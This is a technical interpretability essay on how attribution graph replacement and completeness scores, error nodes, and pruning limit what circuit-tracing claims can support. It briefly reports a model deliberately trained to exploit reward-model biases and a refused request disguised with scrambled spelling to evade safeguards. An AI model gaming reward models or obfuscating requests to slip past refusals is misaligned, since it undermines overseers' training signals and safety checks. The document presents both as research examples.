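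There is also an exact relation. Let $S$ be the average number of steps in the backward walk, counting walks that end at error nodes as well as those that end at tokens. It equals the sum of the weights $v(n)$, once the output probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. A fraction $1 - C$ of all steps lead to an error node, and a walk can reach an error node only once, so

$$1 - R = S\,(1 - C)$$

In the small graph, $S$ is 2.05, and $2.05 \times 0.20 = 0.41$. For the telephone prompt, the reported scores imply an average of about 1.95 steps with the CLT and 2.86 with the PLTs. Both averages are shorter than the path lengths above, as we would expect if error nodes cut many walks short, although the change of prompt could also contribute.

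The relation also narrows down which nodes Ameisen and colleagues average over. If their completeness score included tokens and error nodes as fully explained, scores of 0.80 and 0.61 would imply an average walk of 0.95 steps, which is impossible because every walk takes at least one step. Rounding could raise this to about 1.03, but then hardly any influence would pass through a feature. The average therefore almost certainly leaves out at least some of the nodes that have no inputs.

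A CLT shortens paths by combining repeated steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contains a path of length 7 made entirely of "Copenhagen" features, each amplifying the one before. In the CLT graph, features in layer 1 replace the whole chain. This also avoids the risk that a transcoder misses one of the seven features and the path ends there. The CLT's higher score doesn't necessarily mean that it is closer to the original model. If the original model does amplify "Copenhagen" in layer after layer, the CLT graph leaves out real steps that the PLT graph includes.

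### Scores for open models

Researchers have since published scores for models that anyone can download. In a joint post from five organizations, Lindsey and colleagues compared many types of transcoder on GPT-2 Small, using 260 hand-chosen prompts. They found that CLTs generally did better than PLTs, even with the same number of parameters, and the same was true on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. *CLT-Forge* reports scores for CLTs on both models.

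| Model | Transcoder | Replacement score | Completeness score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | PLTs with skip connections | 0.723 | Not given | Lindsey and colleagues |
| The same, after fine-tuning | PLTs with skip connections | 0.705 | Not given | Lindsey and colleagues |
| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | CLTs | About 0.8 | About 0.95 | *CLT-Forge* |
| GPT-2, for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is' | CLT | 0.77 | Not given | *CLT-Forge* |

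CLT-Forge's score of 0.8 doesn't show that its transcoders are better than Anthropic's, which scored 0.61, because the models and prompts differ. Ameisen and colleagues' pretraining prompts exclude easy tokens, whereas the token after "The opposite of 'large' is" is very easy to predict. The number of active features matters too. A transcoder can usually reconstruct more if more of its features fire, which raises the score but makes the graph harder to read. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues plot replacement scores against the average number of active features per token.

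Small decisions in the evaluation can also change the result. GPT-2 produces an unusually large vector at the first token of any text, which distorted Lindsey and colleagues' scores. They therefore added an extra token to the start of each prompt and left it out of the attribution.

Some published graphs can't have a meaningful replacement score. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to Gemma 3 4B, a model that takes images as well as text. The paper lists token embeddings, active features and output logits as the nodes of its graphs, but not error nodes. If we normalized the inputs in such a graph, every backward walk would end at a token and the score would be 1, however badly the transcoders reconstructed the MLPs. The score of the hand-worked graph would also rise from 0.59 to 1 if we deleted its two error nodes. If a diagram shows no error nodes, a reader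 should therefore check that the underlying graph includes them before drawing any conclusion from their absence.

### Why reconstruction error measures something else

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has a reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an average of 88 active features per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an error of 21.7% and an average of 235 active features per token. Graphs from a CLT the size of the first one can have replacement scores near 0.6, so its 11.5% error does not mean that it explains 88.5% of the 18-layer model's computation.

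Reconstruction error measures the length of the error vector, regardless of its direction. But the edge from an error node to a feature depends on how far the error vector extends in the direction that the feature reads. If the two are at right angles, the edge is zero, no matter how long the error vector is. A much shorter error vector could have a large effect if it points in the direction that determines which of two answers the model gives.

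The units may also differ. Edge weights depend on vector lengths, but the 11.5% may be a ratio of squared lengths, since training minimizes squared error. If so, the typical error vector is about a third as long as the MLP output it corrects ($\sqrt{0.115} \approx 0.34$).

Reconstruction error is also local, since it compares a transcoder's output with the MLP's output at one layer, regardless of where the transcoder's input came from. The replacement score depends on the whole path. Suppose a feature in layer 10 reconstructs its share of the MLP output perfectly but fires because of an error node in layer 4. Its reconstruction error is zero, but the influence that passes through it traces back to an error node.

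Lindsey and colleagues added skip connections to PLTs, so that a linear map runs from the MLP's input straight to its output alongside the sparse features. On GPT-2, this lowered the reconstruction error at a given number of active features but did not improve the replacement score. They think the skip connection passes on errors from earlier layers and amplifies them. Reconstruction error counts everything the skip connection gets right, whereas the replacement score counts only the part that comes from earlier features. Within a single type of transcoder, the two measures were highly correlated, so reconstruction error is still useful for comparing training runs of the same kind.

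Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a set of skip PLTs so that the replacement model for GPT-2, without error nodes, would better match GPT-2's next-token predictions. They hoped this would also make error nodes less important. The KL divergence, which measures how far apart the two models' predictions are, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the share of variance that the transcoders failed to explain hardly changed, from 0.226 to 0.23, and the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705, meaning that slightly more of each graph depended on error nodes.

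### How pruning changes the scores

The scores above mostly describe complete graphs, but people read pruned ones. To prune a graph, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total influence. They then prune the remaining edges the same way, keeping about 98% of the influence. When they score the pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as error.

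They give figures for one acronym prompt at four thresholds:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score | Weighted input from error or removed nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

A person can take in a 27-node graph in one sitting, but 42% of the weighted input to its nodes comes from error nodes, which the graph doesn't explain. The default setting keeps twice as many nodes and still leaves 30% of the weighted input unexplained.

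The pruning threshold is a share of influence summed over nodes, and a path that passes through four nodes adds to that sum four times. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes pruning its graphs to the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the final logit, which a reader might take to mean that the kept features explain 80% of the logit. In the acronym example, the same threshold of 0.80 gives a completeness score of 0.70. The threshold also doesn't measure how much influence came from error nodes before pruning.

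Removing a single node from the hand-worked graph lowers both scores sharply. F1 has the lower influence of the two features, at 0.35, but it is the only link between F2 and most of the prompt. If we remove F1 and count its effect as error, F2 gets 0.8 of its input from errors and 0.2 from a token. The tokens' influence on the logit drops to $0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.24$, so the replacement score falls from 0.59 to 0.24. The completeness score falls from 0.80 to $(0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2)/1.7$, or 0.55.

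Programs can count a removed node as error in more than one way. Lindsey and colleagues add the removed feature's output to the error node at the same layer and position, then take absolute values and normalize, so effects of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose a target node gets 5 from a feature that stays, 3 from a feature that the program removes and −2 from the error node. Before pruning, the error share is 2 out of 10, or 20%. After merging, the error node contributes 1, and its share is 1 out of 6, or about 17%, so the graph looks better explained even though it has lost a feature. If the program had kept the removed feature's 3 separate from the error node's −2, the error share would have been 50%. Most removals will still lower the scores, but two programs can give different scores for the same pruned graph.

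On long prompts, the software may not compute the whole graph. One version of Ameisen and colleagues' algorithm explores the most influential nodes first and counts unexplored nodes as errors until it reaches them. Hanna and Ameisen traced inputs only for the 7,500 most influential features in their Qwen-3 graphs, partly to save memory. A long prompt may therefore score low partly because the program stopped early.

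Pruning also affects how sparse a transcoder should be. Lindsey and colleagues compared sparser transcoders, whose graphs need little pruning, with denser ones that need more. For a final graph of a given size, combining some sparsity with some pruning gave the best replacement scores. They recommend training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then pruning the rest.

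After pruning, researchers usually draw a much smaller diagram by hand, with a few labeled supernodes and arrows. Most readers see these diagrams, but Ameisen and colleagues intentionally do not score them, so a score printed beside a diagram belongs to a larger graph. A low score for a diagram would not necessarily mean that it missed the interesting mechanism, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a math problem" in an addition prompt.

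A simplified circuit can be scored, however. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) sorts features into groups automatically and uses stricter versions of both scores. Its replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that flows through grouped features, and its completeness score is the share of nodes' inputs that comes from grouped features. A feature outside every group does not count as explained, even if it has a good label. These scores describe the circuit the reader sees, but we can't compare them directly with Ameisen and colleagues' figures, which count every feature in the graph.

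### Why 0.61 is not 61% of the logit

Both scores drop the signs of the edges, so they measure shares of total influence, which can differ widely from shares of the output. Suppose the edges into the logit in the hand-worked graph are +7 from F2, +1 from the token and −2 from the error node, and all other edges are positive. The logit is then 6. F2 contributes 7, of which 70% (4.9) traces back to tokens and the rest (2.1) to the error node behind it. With signs included, tokens supply $4.9 + 1 = 5.9$ and error nodes supply $2.1 - 2 = 0.1$. Tokens account for 98% of the logit, but the replacement score is still 0.59.

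In this case the score is more informative than the 98%. Each of the two error effects is about a third as large as the logit, but they nearly cancel, so a signed total would hide them. If one of them changed on a slightly different prompt, the output could change a lot. The score ignores signs, so errors that cancel still count. But this also means we can't tell from a replacement score of 0.61 whether the error nodes pushed the output up, pushed it down or canceled each other out.

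Error nodes with opposite signs occur together in real graphs. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for the Michael Jordan prompt, a feature for discussing basketball has ten error nodes among its listed inputs. Three have positive edges that sum to 0.043, and seven have negative edges that sum to −0.093. Their net effect on the feature is −0.050, but their absolute values sum to 0.136. The feature's largest single input, from another basketball feature, is 0.201.

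Ameisen and colleagues' published pruning code takes the absolute values of edges, but they mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative. In the hand-worked graph with an error edge of −2, the alternative removes that edge completely, so the logit gets 7/8 of its input from F2 and 1/8 from the token, and the replacement score rises from 0.59 to 0.74. It also removes negative edges from features, so the scores no longer reflect anything that works by suppression.

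Because the signs are gone, a feature that pushes the wrong way counts as much as one that pushes the right way. The toy model's sign-reversed features subtract what the neurons add. The edges into its output have sizes 2 from the input, 2 and 3 from the features, and 4 and 6 from the error nodes, for a total of 17. The layer 1 feature gets all its input from the prompt, and the layer 2 feature gets half of its input from the layer 1 error node. The replacement score is therefore

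$$R = \frac{2 + 2 + 3 \times 0.5}{17} \approx 0.32$$

An empty dictionary scored 0.29, slightly worse than features that do the opposite of what the neurons do.

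## What a given share of error allows a graph to claim

We can't tell from a replacement score of 0.6 whether the model's answer would stay the same without the error nodes, because that depends on whether each contribution counts for or against the answer. To find out, we have to keep the sign of each contribution and trace it back to its source.

### Splitting a margin into its sources

The calculation is most useful for a difference between two logits. If the logit of "basketball" exceeds the logit of "golf" by $D$, the model gives "basketball" a probability $e^D$ times as large. On the Michael Jordan prompt, the probabilities are 65% and 7%, so $D$ is about 2.2. An error node that raises both logits equally does not change $D$ or the ratio of the two probabilities. Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer can trace such a difference directly instead of a single logit.

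JumpReLU multiplies a feature's preactivation $h_i$ by a gate $g_i$, which is 1 if feature $i$ is active on the prompt and 0 if it isn't, so the feature's activation is $a_i = g_i h_i$. A feature's inputs come from earlier features, tokens, error nodes and biases, which are constants that a network adds whatever the input is. Ameisen and colleagues' formulas have no biases, but the transcoders that Hanna and colleagues describe have them in both the encoder and the decoder.

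Let the vector $\mathbf{a}$ hold all the feature activations, and let $W$ hold the weights between features on this prompt, including the routes through frozen attention. Let $\mathbf{t}$, $\mathbf{e}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ be the features' direct inputs from tokens, error nodes and biases, and let $G$ be the diagonal matrix of gates. Then

$$\mathbf{a} = G\,(W\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{t} + \mathbf{e} + \mathbf{b}) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbf{a} = M\,(\mathbf{t} + \mathbf{e} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad M = (I - GW)^{-1}G$$

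The inverse exists because edges only run forward. The matrix $M$ sums over every chain of active features, much as $\mathbf{B}$ did for the scores, but it keeps the signs and sizes of the weights.

The logit difference is a sum of the same kind. Let $\mathbf{u}$ hold the features' direct weights to it, and let $t_D$, $e_D$ and $b_D$ be the direct contributions from tokens, error nodes and biases. Substituting for $\mathbf{a}$ gives

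$$D = \underbrace{t_D + \mathbf{u}^{\top} M \mathbf{t}}_{\text{traced to tokens}} + \underbrace{e_D + \mathbf{u}^{\top} M \mathbf{e}}_{\text{from error nodes}} + \underbrace{b_D + \mathbf{u}^{\top} M \mathbf{b}}_{\text{from biases}}$$

Consider two graphs with the same margin of 5 and, for simplicity, no biases:

| | Traced to tokens | From error nodes | Margin | Margin without error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
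| Graph A | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Graph B | −1 | 6 | 5 | −1 |

In both graphs, the model's answer is about 148 times as likely as the other token. Without the error nodes, it is still about 20 times as likely in Graph A, but in Graph B the other token becomes almost 3 times as likely as the model's answer. The features in Graph B may have sensible labels and form a plausible story, but together they push toward an answer the model didn't give, so whatever produced the actual answer is in the error nodes.

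Error contributions can also cancel. If the 2 units in Graph A come from one error node worth +9 and another worth −7, removing both leaves a margin of 3, but removing only the +9 node leaves −4. A stricter test is to add up only the positive error contributions. If they total less than the margin, the answer stays the same whichever error nodes are removed.

### What happens when the gates move

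The split is exact for the one prompt it describes, but it approximates what would happen without the error nodes, because removing some of a feature's input can turn the feature off.

Suppose Graph A has a single feature with a preactivation of 1.0, of which 0.7 comes from tokens and 0.3 from an error node. Its weight to the margin is 5, so it contributes 3.5 traced units and 1.5 units of error. A direct edge from a token adds −0.5 and a direct edge from an error node adds 0.5, which gives Graph A's totals of 3 traced units and 2 units of error. If the feature's threshold is 0.8, removing the error nodes lowers its preactivation to 0.7 and turns it off. The margin then drops to −0.5 instead of 3, and the answer flips.

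The error node supplied only 30% of this feature's input, but the feature wouldn't have fired without it. Error nodes can also keep a feature off by pushing it below its threshold. The split leaves out this effect because an inactive feature contributes nothing to the margin, whatever its inputs are.

Anyone with access to the model can check for such cases by removing the error terms, keeping the attention patterns and denominators frozen, and letting the features recompute their activations. If the new margin is far from the traced part (plus any biases), many gates have changed, and the fixed-gate figures are a poor guide to what the features can produce without the error terms.

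### What an error node hides

In the original model, the whole output comes from the prompt and the model's weights, including the 2 units of error in Graph A. Those units come from the tokens by routes that the graph doesn't contain, because an error node has no inputs. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere".

The graph doesn't show any influence that a word or feature has through an error node. Suppose the word "Dallas" excites some neurons in layer 8 that the transcoder fails to capture, and these neurons help activate a "Texas" feature in layer 12. In the graph, "Texas" gets this input from an error node in layer 8, and no edge connects that node to "Dallas". A reader who traces "Texas" back to its sources will underestimate the effect of "Dallas".

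This can even reverse the order of importance. Suppose that "Dallas" accounts for 2 of the 3 traced units in Graph A and "capital" for 1. If the 2 units from error nodes also depend on "capital", its total is 3, which is more than the total for "Dallas". The hidden contributions could also be larger than 2, because an error node might combine +7 from "capital" with −5 from "Dallas" and still appear in the graph as a single edge worth 2.

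An error node has a known layer and position, and its outgoing edges show which features it excites or inhibits. So a reader can often tell where the missing computation took place and what it affected, though not what caused it.

In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks for an Office macro that searches for passwords, disguising the request with jumbled letters and random capitals, and the model refuses. The attribution graph shows little more than that features related to refusal are active on the "Assistant:" tokens at the end of the prompt. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal features came from.

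The refusal has at least two plausible explanations. The model might have decoded the request and recognized it as harmful, or it might have reacted to the scrambled spelling, which is common in attempts to get around a model's safeguards. If the spelling was responsible, the model might also refuse a harmless request written the same way. The graph supports the claim that refusal features promoted the refusal, but it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

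Ameisen and colleagues aren't surprised that the transcoder did badly here, since the prompt looks so unlike ordinary text. More generally, they attribute missing features to dictionaries that are too small to include a feature for every concept the model represents. Both problems are most likely to affect strange or rare inputs. Hanna and colleagues similarly warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms if much of its flow starts at error nodes.

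### Which claims can survive some error

How much error is acceptable depends on the claim. The malware graph is good enough to show that refusal features contributed to the refusal, but useless for showing what triggered them. Here are four common claims, starting with the one that tolerates the most error:

| Claim | What could make it false | How much error it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| This path contributes | An error next to the path that cancels it | A lot, if the error is elsewhere |
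| This is the main path | A hidden path that carries more influence | Less than the path's lead over its closest rival |
| There is no other path | Any hidden path | None, unless the claim sets a minimum size |
| The model does not use this concept | Any use of the concept that the labeled features miss | None, and even zero error would not be enough |

An error node on an unrelated word doesn't affect the claim that "Texas" features promote "Austin", even if the node has a large influence on the output. An error at the same layer and position as the "Texas" features could affect it, because the error might cancel what those features write. The toy model's sign-reversed features are an extreme case. The layer 2 feature contributes −3 and the error next to it contributes 6, so together they match the 3 contributed by the neuron they replace. To check a claim about one path, a reader should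 therefore look for errors alongside the path's features, especially errors that push the same targets in the opposite direction.

A path can affect the answer without being the main one. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One such bias favored chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Its graph contained a weak path from features for reward-model biases to "chocolate", but general cooking features, such as those for herbs, supported the answer more strongly. Still, when the researchers pushed the bias features below zero, the answer changed to "vegetables". The graph therefore supported the claim that the bias features contribute to the answer, but not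 that they are its main cause.

We can work out how much error a claim about the main path tolerates. In the backward walk from the output, each complete path to a token has a share of the influence, and these shares add up to the replacement score $R$. The remaining $1 - R$ ends at error nodes. In the worst case, all of this hidden influence belongs to the leading path's closest rival. If the leading path has share $P$ and the rival has share $Q$, then $P$ is certain to be larger only if

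$$P > Q + (1 - R)$$

Since $P$ can't be larger than $R$, no path can pass this test unless $R$ is above 0.5.

In the telephone example, the CLT graph scored 0.61, so its leading path must be ahead by more than 39 percentage points to pass. The PLT graph scored 0.37, so no path in it could pass, even one that carried all the traced influence. The same test works for a group of paths, such as all those through a "Texas" supernode.

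The worst case is often too pessimistic, because hidden influence usually comes from many error nodes at different positions, and some of it may belong to the leading path. If the errors are mostly at positions that a rival path doesn't go through, a smaller lead is enough. But an error node whose hidden parts cancel can hide more influence than its edge shows, so passing the test isn't proof either.

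The claim that there is no other path is much harder to support, because even one small error node could be part of such a path. It is also unlikely to be true, since Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel pathways on almost every prompt they investigated, including the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". More realistically, a reader could conclude from a replacement score of 0.95 that no hidden path carries more than 5% of the influence, provided that little influence cancels out inside the error nodes. For a pruned graph, the score has to count removed nodes as error, since they may belong to other paths too.

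The hardest claim to support is that a model does not use some concept. The transcoder may have no feature for the concept, in which case the concept's effects end up in the error nodes. The concept may also be present under the wrong label. Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabeled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as one for sums that end in 5, because such sums followed the feature's activations in the text examples.

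Even an attribution graph with no error can omit part of the explanation, because these graphs normally show only active features. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. When the question is about somebody well known, features for familiar names suppress them, which allows the model to answer. The suppressed features are missing from the graph, even though their suppression is part of why the model answered.

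Lindsey and colleagues encountered this kind of ambiguity when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poems. In about half of the poems, they found features for the planned rhyme word before the model began the line. For the other half, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned a rhyme or the CLT had no features for the word it planned.

How much we can learn from not finding a concept depends on how often the method misses concepts the model uses. Suppose, for illustration, there is a 20% chance that a model uses a certain concept on a prompt. If the method would miss it 70% of the time, a graph without the concept lowers the chance only to about 15%. With a 5% miss rate, the same graph would lower it to about 1%. We can't determine the real miss rate from a graph's replacement score, because the score doesn't show which concepts are missing. Lindsey and colleagues discuss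 the same problem for safety audits. They think their method might catch a dangerous mechanism by luck, but that failing to find one would provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

Shi and colleagues instead rank claims about features by the kind of evidence behind them. Their scale has six levels, with a claim that a feature is present in a model's activations near the bottom and an explanation of the model's computation at the top. Claims near the top require researchers to intervene on a feature and measure how the model's behavior changes. A low share of error doesn't replace such an experiment. It only limits how much of the local replacement model's output remains unexplained.

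### How often errors get in the way

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify. Even in those cases, they think they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They describe their case studies as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in particular contexts but not how common it is.

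The figure of a quarter reflects the researchers' judgment about prompts they chose themselves, not a measurement of error nodes. A graph can also be unsatisfying for other reasons, such as its complexity or a mechanism that depends on attention patterns. The figure still matters for reading published graphs, because researchers publish the ones that taught them something. A newcomer who traces their own prompt should expect a less satisfying result than the published examples.

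*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully understanding models' mechanisms toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months. One reason it gives is that current safety work increasingly needs interpretability.

Experiments that remove error nodes give more direct evidence that errors matter. Marks and colleagues built circuits from autoencoder features and tested each circuit by replacing everything outside it with average values. Leaving out the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model, even when the circuit kept many features. The damage was much less when they left out the error nodes for MLP and attention outputs.

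This difference matters for attribution graphs because transcoder errors are errors in MLP outputs. An autoencoder on the residual stream has to reconstruct everything the model has computed so far, so its errors can damage all of it at once. An MLP output is only one addition to the stream. The residual stream result therefore shows what errors can do, but it is not an estimate of how much a transcoder's errors matter.

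It is also hard to say why removing errors does damage. The errors may contain information that the model needs, or the features may contain enough information but later layers may handle the altered vectors badly because they never encountered similar ones in training. Replacing an error with the error from a similar prompt that has a different answer can help distinguish these explanations. If the output moves toward the other prompt's answer, the error carries information about the prompt. Marks and colleagues measured the importance of their nodes in roughly this way, with pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and error nodes accounted for part of the effect, so some of the missing information is specific to the prompt.

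In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that the errors from inserting a single state-of-the-art autoencoder into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. He wrote that many people outside interpretability didn't realize this, perhaps partly because almost all papers on sparse autoencoders reported the change in loss (the penalty for poor next-token predictions) on a linear scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, since models need far more compute to improve once the loss is already low. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda agreed with the general point but replied that it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into compute. The estimate also predates circuit tracing, so it doesn't tell us how much transcoders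 would worsen a model's predictions today.

### Whether the errors are just noise

Two 2024 studies of sparse autoencoders suggest that reconstruction errors have more structure than random noise, so a large error node could hide mechanisms worth knowing about.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) tests how well a linear function of an autoencoder's input predicts its reconstruction error. The measure is $R^2$, the share of variance that the prediction explains, which would be near 0 if the error were noise unrelated to the input. Across the autoencoders tested, $R^2$ ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 for the error vector and from 0.70 to 0.95 for its squared length. So the size of the error is largely predictable from the input, and the error vector itself is partly predictable. Larger autoencoders also mostly made large errors in the same contexts as smaller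 ones.

An error can be predictable without containing a missing concept. If an autoencoder reproduced every vector at 90% of its proper length, its error would always be 10% of the input. A linear map could predict this error perfectly, but the error would contain no concept the features had missed. Engels and colleagues suggested that the linearly predictable part of the error contains features the autoencoder hasn't learned yet, and that the rest is mostly a product of the autoencoder itself. If they are right, a typical error node mixes the model's own computation with mistakes the substitute introduced, and we can't tell from its edges how much of each it contains.

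In *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological*, Gurnee (2024) compared the effects of replacing a vector inside GPT-2 Small with the autoencoder's reconstruction and of moving the same vector an equal distance in a random direction. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions by roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence, so an error's length is a poor guide to its effect.

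Later work made these errors look less unusual. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) argued that purely random directions are too easy a comparison, because many of them hardly affect the model. When they instead compared the errors with random changes that resemble the model's real activations, the errors' effect was no longer abnormally large. This weakens the idea that autoencoders make uniquely harmful mistakes, but it doesn't make the errors harmless, since it suggests that they lie in directions the model uses.

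All of these results come from autoencoders. A transcoder can go wrong in an additional way, because it has to predict what an MLP computes from its input, but the fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders show a similar gap between the size of an error and its effect. Their errors stayed about as large after fine-tuning but did less damage, presumably because they now pointed in directions that mattered less to the output. Shi and colleagues' 2026 survey still lists the unexplained part of the activations, which researchers call "dark matter", among the documented failures of feature-based methods, along with errors that accumulate when substitutes replace several layers at once.

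## Why small error nodes still leave the mechanism open

Small errors don't confirm any of the conclusions drawn from an attribution graph, even though large errors limit what we can conclude. The features may reproduce every MLP output on a prompt perfectly and still compute those outputs differently from the original model's neurons.

### Features that ignore their input

At input 2, the neurons of the two-layer toy model output 2 and 3, and the final output is 7. Suppose the transcoder has one feature in each layer, and the layer 1 feature always outputs 2 and the layer 2 feature always outputs 3, whatever the input. Both reconstructions are exact at input 2, so the error terms are zero, and the local replacement model outputs $2 + 2 + 3 = 7$. At input 3 it outputs $3 + 2 + 3 = 8$, whereas the original outputs 11.

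An empty dictionary gave the same two outputs, 7 and 8. The error terms stored the numbers 2 and 3 then, and the features store them now. The two substitutes respond identically to every input, but the replacement score rises from 2/7 to 1 because no influence starts at an error node. The completeness score also rises to 1.

A careful reader could catch these features, since no token or earlier feature feeds into them. A signed split of the output would attribute 5 of the 7 units to biases. Other wrong features are harder to spot. Suppose a neuron takes as input a quantity $p$ that depends on one word of the prompt, and the feature that replaces it takes a quantity $q$ that depends on another word. If $p$ and $q$ both equal 2 on this prompt, the feature's output is exactly right. The graph has no error node and no suspicious bias, but it attributes the output to the wrong word. If $p$ and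 $q$ are equal throughout the training data, the reconstruction loss is the same whichever one the transcoder uses.

### Comparing the errors at two inputs

For a single MLP, we can work out exactly how far the substitute's response will be from the original's. Let $f(x)$ be the true output of the MLP at input $x$, let $T(x)$ be the transcoder's reconstruction, and let $e(x) = f(x) - T(x)$ be the error. The local substitute for $x$ stores $e(x)$ and adds it to whatever the transcoder outputs. If the input moves to $x'$, the two outputs are

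$$\text{original: } T(x') + e(x'), \qquad \text{substitute: } T(x') + e(x)$$

The reconstruction is the same in both, so the original minus the substitute is

$$e(x') - e(x)$$

The gap depends on how much the error changes between the two inputs, and the graph for $x$ contains only $e(x)$. Three cases show how little $e(x)$ reveals by itself:

| Transcoder | $e(x)$ | $e(x')$ | Gap at $x'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
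| The toy model's layer 1 feature that always outputs 2, from input 2 to input 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A reconstruction that is always 10 too low | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A reconstruction with small errors at both inputs | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The reconstruction that is always 10 too low has by far the largest error, yet the substitute built from it predicts every response perfectly. A low replacement score therefore doesn't prove that a graph predicts badly. But a reader who has only one graph can't know that the error is constant, so a large error still limits what they can conclude from that graph.

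If the errors at both inputs are no longer than $\varepsilon$, the gap can't be longer than $2\varepsilon$. Anyone using a graph to predict what happens when "Dallas" becomes another city should therefore also run the original model on the second prompt and compare the error terms.

With several layers, the gap also has another source. After the first replaced MLP, the two models may pass different inputs to the next one. If the original's next MLP receives $x'$ and the substitute's receives $\tilde{x}'$, the gap in that MLP's output is

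$$\bigl[e(x') - e(x)\bigr] + \bigl[T(x') - T(\tilde{x}')\bigr]$$

In the toy model with constant features, the second bracket is zero because the reconstruction never changes. Layer 1 contributes a gap of 1. In layer 2, the original neuron outputs 5 and the feature outputs 3, which adds a gap of 2. The two gaps add up to 3, the difference between 11 and 8.

In a trained model, the second bracket can make small gaps grow from layer to layer, so a close fit at each layer doesn't guarantee a close fit overall. Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders whose final normalized errors, measured one transcoder at a time, were 0.001 to 0.011 in the text part of the image generator and 0.04 to 0.30 in the image part. These figures don't measure what happens when all 32 transcoders run together and pass their errors on. Mazur and colleagues tested that separately by generating full images.

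### A tiny error with a steep slope

Even an error that is small at every input doesn't settle how a model responds to very small changes. Consider

$$e(x) = \varepsilon \sin\!\left(\frac{x}{\varepsilon^2}\right), \qquad e'(x) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \cos\!\left(\frac{x}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

The error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, but its slope reaches $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the error is at most 0.01 and its slope at $x = 0$ is 100. If the original function is $f(x) = x$, its slope is 1, and the transcoder's slope at zero is $1 - 100 = -99$. The transcoder reproduces the output at zero exactly, but its response to a small change in $x$ has the wrong sign and is 99 times too large.

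The edges of an attribution graph come from slopes like these, so they could all be wrong even when the error nodes are tiny. The substitute's slopes are more reliable over larger changes in the input. If the input moves by a distance $\delta$, the substitute's average slope over that distance can be wrong by at most $2\varepsilon/\delta$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 0.02 when $\delta$ is 1 and 20 when $\delta$ is 0.001.

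A real transcoder has finite weights, so its error can't oscillate arbitrarily fast. The sine example shows only that the size of an error doesn't limit its slope. To measure how well a trained transcoder's slopes match those of the layer it replaces, researchers compare their Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian at a given input is the table of slopes of each output number with respect to each input number. The cosine similarity of two Jacobians is 1 if their entries are proportional and near 0 if they are unrelated.

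*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on the 18-layer model. The match appeared to get worse as the transcoders got larger, although larger transcoders generally reconstruct MLP outputs better. So error nodes can shrink while the transcoders' slopes become less accurate.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a transcoder and the MLP it replaces in the open model Gemma 3 4B. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because a transcoder with 50 active features can pass on changes in at most 50 independent directions, while the model's residual stream has 2,560 dimensions. But this limit doesn't explain the whole mismatch. An MLP cut down to the same number of active neurons has the same limit, yet in late layers its Jacobian's similarity to the full MLP's was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than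 the transcoder's.

A perfect match may not be desirable. Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that a feature spread over 10 neurons also picks up small slopes from the other concepts those neurons help represent. A good transcoder should leave these slopes out. A similarity of 0.3 is therefore a reason to be cautious about the edges, but it doesn't mean that 70% of the mechanism is wrong.

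### A transcoder that memorized an example

Olah's note also describes a small trained transcoder whose mechanism is wrong in a way we can inspect. The original function replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. It treats every number separately, using one neuron for positive values and another for negative ones. When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, it learned almost exactly these neurons.

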